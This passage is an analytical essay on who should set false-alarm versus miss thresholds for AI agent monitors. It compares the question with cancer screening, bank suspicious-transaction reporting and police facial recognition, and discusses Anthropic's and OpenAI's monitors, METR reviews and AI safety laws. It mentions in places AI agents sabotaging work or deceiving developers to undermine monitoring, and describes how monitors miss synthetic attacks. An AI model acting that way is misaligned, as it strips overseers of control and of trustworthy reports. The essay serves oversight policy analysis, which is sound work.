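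On the 2023 figures, a 36% rise in positive results means about 32,000 more people test positive. England has therefore accepted roughly 48 extra positive results for each extra cancer found, or about 12 for each extra cancer or high-risk polyp. As with sabotage, the ratio depends heavily on what counts as a catch.

The committee recommended a threshold of 20, but England used 120 because it had too few colonoscopies for a lower one. Scotland has always used 80, and in 2023 about 32,000 people in England had a result that would have led to further tests there. Because the committee published its recommendation, anyone can compare it with the threshold England used and ask the government about the difference. A company that set its monitor's threshold to suit its reviewers' workload would probably leave no such record.

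### When a correct result does the harm

The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 decision on prostate cancer depended less on false positives than on what happens after a correct result. The screening test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. The committee and Cancer Research UK published estimates of what would happen if 1,000 men aged 50 to 60 had the test.

| Outcome | Men |
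|---|---|
| Positive PSA test | About 100 |
| Positive scan, followed by a biopsy | 34 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 28 |
| Cancer that would never have harmed them | Up to 20 |
| Unnecessary treatment | Up to 12 |
| Lives saved | Up to 2 |

The scan clears about two thirds of the positive tests before anyone needs a biopsy, much as the slow stage of Claude Code's monitor removes most of the fast stage's false alarms. The worst harm falls on men whose cancer would never have troubled them. The committee calls diagnosing such a cancer overdiagnosis, and distinguishes it from a false positive. Five years after surgery, almost 20% of men leak urine and 50% have erectile problems. A count of false alarms per catch would miss the harm to overdiagnosed men, because each of them is a catch. It would also miss the harm if an AI monitor correctly flagged a trivial act and the developer then withdrew a useful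 model.

To compare a death prevented with a lasting injury, the modellers used quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. Suppose that each of the 12 men treated unnecessarily loses a tenth of a year's health annually for 15 years, a total of 18 years for the group, and that each death prevented adds ten years. These weights are invented, but the numbers of deaths prevented come from two trials. One found 0.9 per 1,000 men invited to screening after 15 years, and the other found about 2.2 after 23 years. Screening would then lose 18 years of health and gain 9 based on the first trial or about 22 based on the second, so it would do more harm than good only if the first trial's figure were used.

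The UK National Screening Committee used a far more detailed model. Its *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) explain that members relied mainly on calculations that allow for a range of inputs, because the progression and detection of prostate cancer are uncertain. They concluded that screening all men would probably do more harm than good. They recommended screening only men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful BRCA2 variant and a family history of related cancers, with a PSA test every two years.

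Nearly 1,000 people and organisations responded to the UK National Screening Committee's 12-week consultation on prostate cancer screening, and many members of the public wanted screening for all men. Some had misunderstood the model and thought it sent men straight from a blood test to a biopsy. The committee did not widen the programme, and after discussing the risk to men with BRCA1 variants with geneticists, it removed them from its draft (*Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting*, 2026).

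Scientists estimated the benefits and harms in public, and the elected government took responsibility for the final decision. In a written statement to Parliament, the health minister Sharon Hodgson (2026) announced that the government had accepted the recommendation for England, and acknowledged that this would disappoint some people.

The charity Prostate Cancer Research strongly disagrees with the decision in its *Screening Update* because it excludes most men at higher risk, including Black men. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2025) estimated that testing Black men every four years between the ages of 50 and 62 would find 571 more cancers over 15 years and prevent 7 to 11 deaths. The committee excluded them because no large trial had given strong evidence on the balance of benefit and harm for Black men, not because it had evidence of harm.

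Requiring proof before acting protects people from harmful screening programmes, but it also leaves the groups that researchers have studied least without a programme. The UK government is spending up to £18 million more on a trial called TRANSFORM, which will invite all eligible Black men aged 45 to 74. It is also funding the upkeep of the UK National Screening Committee's prostate cancer screening model for three more years so that the committee can add new evidence, according to the committee's *UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open and under review* (2026).

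### How many false positives women would accept

A committee could instead ask people directly for a ratio. In a 1997 postal survey, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues asked 479 American women with no history of breast cancer how many false positive mammograms would be acceptable for each life saved (*US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, 2000).

| False positives acceptable per life saved | Share of women |
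|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | About 37% |
| 500 to 9,999 | About 26% |
| 10,000 or more | 37% |

The best estimate of the actual number was 30 to 200, so most of the women would have tolerated far more false positives than screening produced. Having had a false positive made little difference. Of the 76 women who had, 39% would still accept 10,000 or more.

No single number could represent these answers. A figure of 2,000 would be at least four times too high for more than a third of the women, and at least five times too low for another third. But as decision curve analysis showed for doctors, differences in values matter only when they change the decision. Women who would accept 500 false positives per life saved and women who would accept 10,000 can both support a programme that produces 200. They would disagree about a more sensitive test that added 2,000 false positives for each further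 life saved.

A screening programme can also let people act on their own values without setting a separate threshold for each person. A woman who dreads a false alarm can decline the invitation, and the UK committee's criteria require the programme to give her evidence to help her decide. Individuals have much less choice about a threshold that also affects other people. For example, a user who would accept more risk to avoid interruptions may be running an agent on a server that colleagues share.

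The answer of 10,000 may not have been carefully considered. In the same survey, 62% of women didn't want to take false positives into account at all, so some may have picked any very large number. Their replies also depended on which harms they knew about. Only 6% had heard of ductal carcinoma in situ, an abnormality that may never become invasive cancer but usually leads to treatment. After reading a short explanation, 60% wanted to take it into account. The respondents were also wealthier and better educated than American women in general, and almost all were white.

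Asking the question differently produces a ratio that sounds quite different. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European survey of 1,018 women, more than 60% of whom would accept a 20% false positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about seven false positives per cancer found. The two surveys are consistent, since finding a cancer isn't the same as saving a life, and the European women may have been willing to accept more false positives. But an organisation that quoted either number as "what women want" would omit most of what the women were asked.

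The harm of a false positive is uncertain too. The same review reports two European studies in which women were still worse off psychologically three years after a false positive, and an American study in which the extra anxiety disappeared within a year. People with the same values could therefore still choose different ratios.

### Why banks report too much

Banks monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to a government agency, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. A bank's software typically raises an alert when payments match a set pattern, such as large cash deposits that are quickly sent abroad. Staff then decide which alerts to report. The bank therefore has two thresholds, one in the software and one in its staff's judgement. Regulators inspect the bank's work and can penalise it for failing to report.

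Missing a case of money laundering can hurt a bank more than filing an unnecessary report. If the authorities discover the miss, the bank may have to pay a large fine. An unnecessary report takes some staff time at the bank, but the agency that receives it has to read it, and an innocent customer may come under suspicion.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents a formal model of banks that face fines if they fail to report money laundering. In the model, when the fines are excessive, banks also report transactions that are only slightly suspicious, which makes their reports less informative.

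A simplified version with invented numbers shows each step. A bank has three groups of unusual transactions.

| Group | Transactions | Chance that each is laundering | Laundering transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Somewhat suspicious | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Slightly odd | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

Preparing a report costs the bank $50. Let E be the expected fine for an unreported laundering transaction, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover the failure. If p is the chance that a transaction is laundering, the bank saves money by reporting when

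p × E > $50.

With no fine, the bank would report nothing. If the fine, E, is $500, it reports only the very suspicious transactions, because 40% of $500 is $200, while 4% is $20. Raising E to $5,000 adds the second group, and $100,000 adds the third.

The agency can investigate only 100 reports, and from the outside they all look alike, so it picks at random.

| Expected fine, E | Reports | Laundering transactions reported | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering found by 100 investigations |
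|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| $5,000 | 1,100 | 80 | 7.3% | 7.3 |
| $100,000 | 21,100 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

In this example, the harshest fine makes the bank report every laundering transaction, but the agency finds almost none of them. Both act sensibly, since the bank avoids a fine at the lowest cost to itself and the agency uses the only reports it has. The problem arises because the bank doesn't count the agency's time when deciding what to report.

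The official who sets the fine therefore also sets the false alarm ratio, perhaps without realising it. A regulator could reduce the fine, or charge the bank for each report. If E is $100,000, a fee of $5,000 raises the cost of a report to $5,050, so the bank reports only transactions with more than about a 5% chance of being laundering, which brings the number of reports back to 100. The fee makes the bank take account of the time its reports use up at the agency, though charging someone for reporting a crime sounds perverse. A fee set too high would stop the bank reporting anything. A penalty for careless reports could have a similar effect to a fee.

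The result is much weaker if the agency can tell the reports apart. If the bank attached an honest estimate of p to each one, the agency could start with the highest and find 40 cases even when E was $100,000. But banks have a reason to inflate their estimates, since a low one would look bad if the transaction later turned out to be laundering. Reports can also be useful without an immediate investigation, such as when the police look up a suspect's name years later. The model fits best when officials read reports individually and have too little time.

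Takáts found the empirical evidence consistent with the model. Later evidence on supervision is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed Italian data to compare how banks' reporting changed after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action. The additional reports were not all low quality, despite fears raised by the "crying wolf" theory.

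This counts against the simple claim that pressure from regulators only produces uninformative reports, but it doesn't refute Takáts, whose argument concerns excessive fines. An inspector can criticise a bank for poor reports as well as missing ones, whereas a fine for missed laundering punishes only failing to report. More good reports are also of limited use if the agency has no time to read them. In work on the same effect, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still describe excessive and useless reporting as a crucial shortcoming that anti-money-laundering systems must address.

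A bank cannot easily judge its own threshold, because it knows how many reports it has filed but not which of them helped an investigation. Only the authorities can supply that information, and they would first have to decide what counts as helping, since a report might lead to a conviction or just confirm an address. Counting only convictions would make most reports look useless, while counting every report that someone opened would make over-reporting look productive.

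A law that fined AI developers only for missed sabotage could likewise lead them to pass every doubtful flag to a government agency.

### A facial recognition threshold in public view

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software scores how similar each face is to those on the list and alerts officers when a score passes the threshold. Officers then decide whether to stop the person.

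London's Metropolitan Police publishes the threshold and results for each deployment of live facial recognition. According to its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), cameras in Ilford compared an estimated 18,285 faces with a watchlist of 16,843 people over six hours on 6 January, using a minimum threshold of 0.64. They produced 12 alerts, all correct, which led to seven arrests. The first four deployments of the year scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of them recorded as false. Police made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases, so even a correct match often didn't lead to an arrest.

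This is more than most organisations disclose about an alarm system, but the record does not show who chose the 0.64 threshold, why they chose it, or how many more wanted people a lower threshold would have found.

The published error rates use two different denominators. In its 2025 annual report, the force gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or ten people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The local news site SE Londoner calculated from deployment records that the rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, but these are evidently shares of alerts, not faces. The 0.0003% is a false alarm rate, while the 0.56% implies a precision of more than 99%. Better software may explain some of the improvement since 2020, but precision would also rise if the watchlist included more people who were likely to walk past.

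A trial by the British Transport Police shows why both figures are necessary. It scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That false alarm rate, about 0.0003%, is almost the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct. One alert is too few to judge a system by, but a lower base rate would produce this kind of gap.

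Neither figure includes misses. A force could estimate the miss rate by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras, as airports test screeners with fake weapons.

An average false alert rate can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That claim depends on who was in the crowds. If half of the people scanned were Black and everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert, eight or more out of ten would occur about 5% of the time. If 40% were Black, it would occur about 1% of the time. The makeup of the watchlist also matters, because a face is more likely to resemble someone on a list with many similar faces. A force that wants people to accept its explanation should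 publish the ethnic makeup of the crowds and the watchlist along with the error rate.

The harm of a false alert also depends on how officers respond. A camera mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. The law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that police stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The stop lasted 30 minutes, although he had shown several identity documents, according to SE Londoner. The officers could have ended it much sooner by accepting his documents, without any change to the threshold.

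### What the courts objected to

Edward Bridges challenged an earlier facial recognition system that South Wales Police had used in a pilot project. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that this use was unlawful. It interfered with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and such interference must be "in accordance with law". According to the law firm Gowling WLG, officers had too much discretion over when to use the technology and whom to look for, without clear enough guidance.

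*Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (Tomlinson, 2020) summarises two other faults the court found. The force had not properly assessed the effects on data protection, and it had not met its legal duty to consider equality. Gowling WLG concludes that users of such systems should check for bias themselves. The court still accepted that the use of the technology was proportionate overall. Its main objection was that the rules gave individual officers too much discretion, not that the software made too many mistakes.

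Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a second challenge, against the policy the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. They argued that it still gave officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the case focused narrowly on whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough, and left significant questions open.

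Those cases usefully made police write down their rules, but they don't establish that 0.64 is the right threshold. A policy could state exactly where the cameras may go and who may be on the watchlist, and still produce more false stops than the arrests justify. Judges are well placed to decide whether a force has followed the law, but comparing the errors at 0.60 and 0.64 requires test data and a view about how many false stops an arrest is worth.

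### Who has to answer for both errors

The arrangements differ in how far the person choosing the threshold has to consider both kinds of error.

| | Cancer screening | Money laundering | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the threshold** | Ministers, on a committee's advice and within hospitals' capacity | Each bank | The police force |
| **Who bears a false alarm** | The person screened, and patients waiting for the same tests | The agency and the customer | The person stopped |
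| **Who bears a miss** | The person screened | The public, and the bank if it is fined | The public |
| **Who can challenge the choice** | The public, in a consultation, and Parliament | Regulators | Anyone with grounds to sue |

The UK National Screening Committee has to weigh false positives, overdiagnosis and missed cancers together, and it publishes its reasons before ministers decide. Its members don't gain from finding more cancers or save money by finding fewer. This made the choice of bowel cancer threshold open to challenge, but it didn't guarantee that hospitals could carry it out. The threshold took eight years to begin falling, and the committee's *Bowel cancer* page still dates the last review to 2018, with the next due in 2023 or 2024.

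A bank answers to a regulator that can inspect its work, but fines give it much more reason to avoid misses than false alarms. Customers and the public have no practical way to find out what its threshold is. Supervision would work better if regulators also held banks responsible for reports that waste investigators' time and told banks which reports had been useful.

The Metropolitan Police publishes its threshold and its false alerts, so outsiders know more about its errors than about any bank's. But a force can point to arrests as successes, while people like Thompson bear the harm of false alerts. He could challenge the policy only in court, after he had been harmed, and he lost. Outsiders could use the published results to criticise the threshold, but they had no authority to change it.

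Openness is also easier in medicine than in banking, where money launderers who learn the threshold can change their behaviour to avoid it. Banks therefore have a good reason to keep their exact rules private, but they could still publish how many alerts they review and how many they report. The authorities could publish how many of those reports helped an investigation.

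## Who sets the ratio for AI monitors today

The companies that develop AI agents also decide how sensitive the monitors are. Customers can switch off some monitors and governments can demand safety plans, but neither sets the error rate. Banks also choose their own settings for detecting money laundering, but regulators inspect those settings, whereas AI developers still decide most of what outsiders see.

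### What customers can change in Claude Code

Anthropic calls its automatic checks auto mode. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on four of its subscription plans have started in this mode unless the user had already chosen another. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing their default. Anthropic describes three groups with some control over auto mode.

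| | Anthropic | An organisation's administrators | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default for new sessions** | Chose automatic checks | Can pin a different default or disable auto mode | Can switch to another mode |
| **Actions the monitor should never approve** | Put sending code or secrets outside on the list | Can add other actions | Can leave auto mode or run the command by hand |
| **Repeated blocks** | Set the limits of three in a row and twenty a session | – | Takes over when a session reaches a limit |
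| **How suspicious an action must look** | Wrote the monitor's instructions | – | – |

The last row is the threshold, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no way for a customer to make the monitor stricter or more lenient overall. A hospital might accept ten times as many interruptions to prevent a few more deletions. It can forbid particular actions, but otherwise its main choice is whether to use the monitor.

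That choice reveals very little about what a customer wants. In the worked example, a company offered only setting B should keep it if its R is above about 14. A company with an R of 20 and one with an R of 20,000 would both keep it, although the second would much prefer the more sensitive setting A. Administrators at Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, which suggests they thought it was better than the alternatives, but not that they agreed with its threshold.

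The monitor should block every action on the forbidden list, however good the user's reason is. A user with a good reason can still run the command themselves, so a false alarm takes up a minute or two of the user's time. That makes a very strict rule easier to justify.

Anthropic can also change the ratio for everybody by updating the monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened it by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't report what happened to false alarms, so a customer can't tell whether the improvement came with more interruptions. The extra information may have reduced both kinds of error, but a lower threshold would also have reduced the miss rate, while raising more false alarms.

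Customers can count how often the monitor blocks something, but the count doesn't show how many blocks were false alarms. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the monitor is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But at Anthropic's published false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to review a sample of the blocks to estimate how many were justified.

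In August, Anthropic stopped charging users on these plans for the monitor's extra computing. This removed one small reason to turn the monitor off that was unrelated to how well it worked.

### Who loses work when OpenAI stops a conversation

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' software use them. Its misalignment monitor checks what agents do through the API when the consequences could be serious, such as when they transfer sensitive data. OpenAI publishes instructions for responding to a flag, but it doesn't publish the monitor's threshold or error rates, or describe any way to adjust its sensitivity.

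When the monitor stops a conversation, the deployer's software receives an error. OpenAI tells the deployer to halt further actions, avoid automatic retries, keep its records and have the person responsible review the agent's work. OpenAI says that a flag doesn't establish wrongdoing. But even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the agent may not be able to continue where it stopped, because the API has no general way to resume the conversation.

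The company that chooses the threshold therefore loses much less from a false alarm than the company whose work the alarm stops. The following invented figures illustrate the difference.

| | Loss from a missed act | Loss from a false stop | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $10,000 | $500 | 20 |
| OpenAI | $90,000 | $20 | 4,500 |
| Both together | $100,000 | $520 | 192 |

If OpenAI considered only its own losses, it would accept up to 4,500 false stops to catch one more act of sabotage, and those stops would cost deployers $2.25 million in lost work. A deployer considering only its own losses would accept no more than 20, which is too few once OpenAI's losses are counted. OpenAI has a reason to limit false stops, since customers who keep losing work may move to a competitor. But customers can't easily tell which company has fewer false stops if none publishes a false alarm rate.

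Deployers have some influence through the way they connect to OpenAI's models. Depending on the type of connection, the monitor can either identify a continuing conversation and stop it or only send an alert. This monitor does not cover one widely used type of connection, although OpenAI's other safety checks still apply. A programmer who chose a connection for convenience years ago may have unknowingly decided how much monitoring their company gets.

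The alerts a deployer receives contain at most a category of concern, and sometimes no reason at all, including for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep. OpenAI also warns that alerts don't form a complete audit history. A deployer can still estimate its own false alarm rate by keeping records, though it can't estimate misses this way. If it had 50,000 conversations and 200 alerts, and its staff judged 190 of the alerts harmless, the false alarm rate would be about 0.4%.

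Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the value ratio behind these settings. Anthropic's error rates allow a rough inference. Adding the second stage to Claude Code's monitor implied an upper limit on R, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing what base rate Anthropic had in mind, and the company may not have thought about the choice in these terms. OpenAI's API documentation has too little information for even a rough inference. A company could publish its value ratio in one sentence, for example by saying that it would accept 2,000 unnecessary retries to prevent one destructive action.

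### Monitors inside the companies

When a developer monitors its own internal agents, no customer can switch the monitor off or complain about it. GovAI examined what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their offline monitoring and concluded that outsiders couldn't judge how well it worked overall. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a correct flag before a person sees it. OpenAI relied on comparing its monitor with employees' own reports, which can't test the monitor on subtler cases.

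| What companies should do | What outsiders could then judge |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment | How much activity no monitor reads |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Whether later filters throw away correct flags |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Whether people recognise sabotage when they see it |
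| Report the delay between an attack and its detection | How much harm a response could still prevent |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones | Whether the second and third figures mean anything |

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that a company responds to. If a company monitors 95% of its agents' output, 80% of synthetic attacks reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 70% of those, the company responds to about 53% of attacks. A reader who saw only the monitor's 80% would greatly overestimate that share.

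All five recommendations are about misses, so a company could follow every one without revealing how many false alarms its monitor raises or how many flags its reviewers can handle. GovAI's priorities make sense, because missed sabotage would harm the public, while the company already bears the burden of its own false alarms. But an outsider who learned that a company misses 47% of attacks would also need to know how many more reviewers it would take to miss fewer. If halving the miss rate would take two more reviewers, the company has little excuse for not doing it, but if it would take two thousand, the outsider might prefer that the company limit what its agents can do.

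Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring, which covers tests of the offline monitors and safeguards that block actions. The report gives its overall conclusions in words rather than numbers. It describes catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment (a hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour very widely) as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One careful reader could take that to mean 55% and another 75%, and they would then disagree about whether the monitors were sensitive enough.

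METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

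Some readers of the internal version of the report thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. The public therefore knows that the published evidence is too favourable, but not by how much. Anthropic could keep the examples confidential and still publish an error rate that included them.

### What an outside evaluator can do

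The terms of METR's review gave Anthropic a good deal of control. METR worked only from Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but changed none of their conclusions.

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. They can now look for evidence themselves instead of relying on the company's summary.

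An evaluator may not be able to publish all of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such an arrangement can work, although it concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than how the company monitors its agents. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Under the same terms, an evaluator could tell the public that a monitor missed too much sabotage, but might not be able to publish the miss rate.

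Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and they are too close to Anthropic's. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

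The point about authority seems right, since METR can criticise a threshold but can't order Anthropic to change it. But Gyges wrote in September, and METR's October review was hardly the work of a captive evaluator. Preparing material for METR has also helped Anthropic find its own mistakes, without an outsider having to order a search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of test runs that had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

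OpenAI has also let METR test its internal monitoring. The pilot exercise found several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

OpenAI decides for itself which confirmed cases of misalignment to disclose, under a process it published in September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standards.

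OpenAI favours disclosure when it is unsure whether an incident matters, so it has chosen a fairly low threshold for publication. That should give outsiders more cases to study. But under this process, an employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal only to senior leadership. The number of disclosures also depends on how much the monitors and employees detect, so a rise could mean worse behaviour, better monitoring or both.

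### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires published safety plans and incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they define the level of risk they will accept and justify it to the European Commission's AI Office.

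Neither these laws nor the code sets a false alarm rate, a miss rate or a number of flags that reviewers must be able to handle. A developer must explain how it manages the risk from its internal agents, but it chooses the figures itself and may not have to give any.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A developer that promised that at least 80% of synthetic attacks would reach a reviewer could face a penalty if only 60% did, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only to monitor its agents appropriately. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to keep error rates out of their frameworks, even though outsiders need those rates to judge the monitors.

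The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness, because it applies only once the developer notices an incident. A developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that raised its monitor's threshold would probably discover and report fewer incidents. Banks that face heavy fines for missing money laundering have the opposite incentive, to report too much.

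European law gives a regulator more scope to ask questions. The Commission can evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could reject a company's claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps partly because the monitor is weak. Even then, the company would propose the level of risk and the Commission would respond.

Companies can also keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its obligations in California and the EU, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks. The two can define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI says its own policy sometimes goes further than the law, which a company should be free to do. But a reader who wants to know which acts the monitors are supposed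 to catch may find two answers, and a regulator can enforce only one of them.

Anthropic also has a compliance framework, which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. That defence has some merit, since a threshold fixed by law could be out of date when the next model arrives. A company could keep its flexibility while committing to publish its error rates every quarter, whatever they turn out to be.

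### Britain's advisers and America's proposals

The UK has no law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI. UK AISI has tested many of the leading models before release, but it relies on companies' goodwill because it can't compel them to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

AISI stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to develop best practice with the industry, and that practice could later inform formal technical standards. Such a standard might specify how to measure a miss rate, which would make companies' figures comparable, but leave each company to decide how high a rate to accept.

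*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first was that Britain had not defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others included the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about safety. If UK AISI concluded that a developer's monitor missed too much, it could tell the developer, but the developer could keep its threshold.

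In the United States, the argument is over how much power a federal law should give the government. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that it also set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's systems. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Proof that a monitor missed a third of known sabotage would probably not have met that test, because a weak safeguard can go a long time without causing a disaster. Anthropic later said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

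Amodei's proposals go further. In a September essay, he called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR lacks the government authority that a bank supervisor has.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would answer part of that objection. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

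Evaluators inside a company could examine the threshold, the flags and the reviewers' workload together, which no outsider can do from published documents. The waiting period could give them time to measure the monitor's miss rate on the new model before that model did important work. A government could use the power to block training to refuse permission until a developer's monitors improved, though this power is much less precise than a power to change the threshold. The government would then have to decide how many missed acts were too many, and how many false alarms to impose on the developer to prevent them.

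## Who has the best claim to set it

If data alone could show the right false alarm ratio, whoever has the best data should choose it, and that will usually be the developer. But if the ratio expresses how much people mind each kind of error, technical skill gives nobody a special right to choose it. Philosophers of science have debated a very similar question since the mid-twentieth century, namely whether scientists can do their work without judging which mistakes would be worse.

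### Whether experts can avoid the choice

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, because no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. Somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

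In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued instead that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses, report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer of the batch than a vet inoculating a pet monkey, so a scientist who declares it acceptable or unacceptable may mislead one of them. If both had to meet the doctor's standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

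A monitor's flag has the same defect as the scientist's verdict. Suppose a session has a 2% chance of containing sabotage. Under the expected-cost rule, a deployer with an R of 20 should skip this session, because it should review only those above about 4.8%. A deployer with an R of 200 should review it, since its cut-off is about 0.5%, so no single flag can suit both. On Jeffrey's view, the developer should report the 2% and let each deployer apply its own cut-off.

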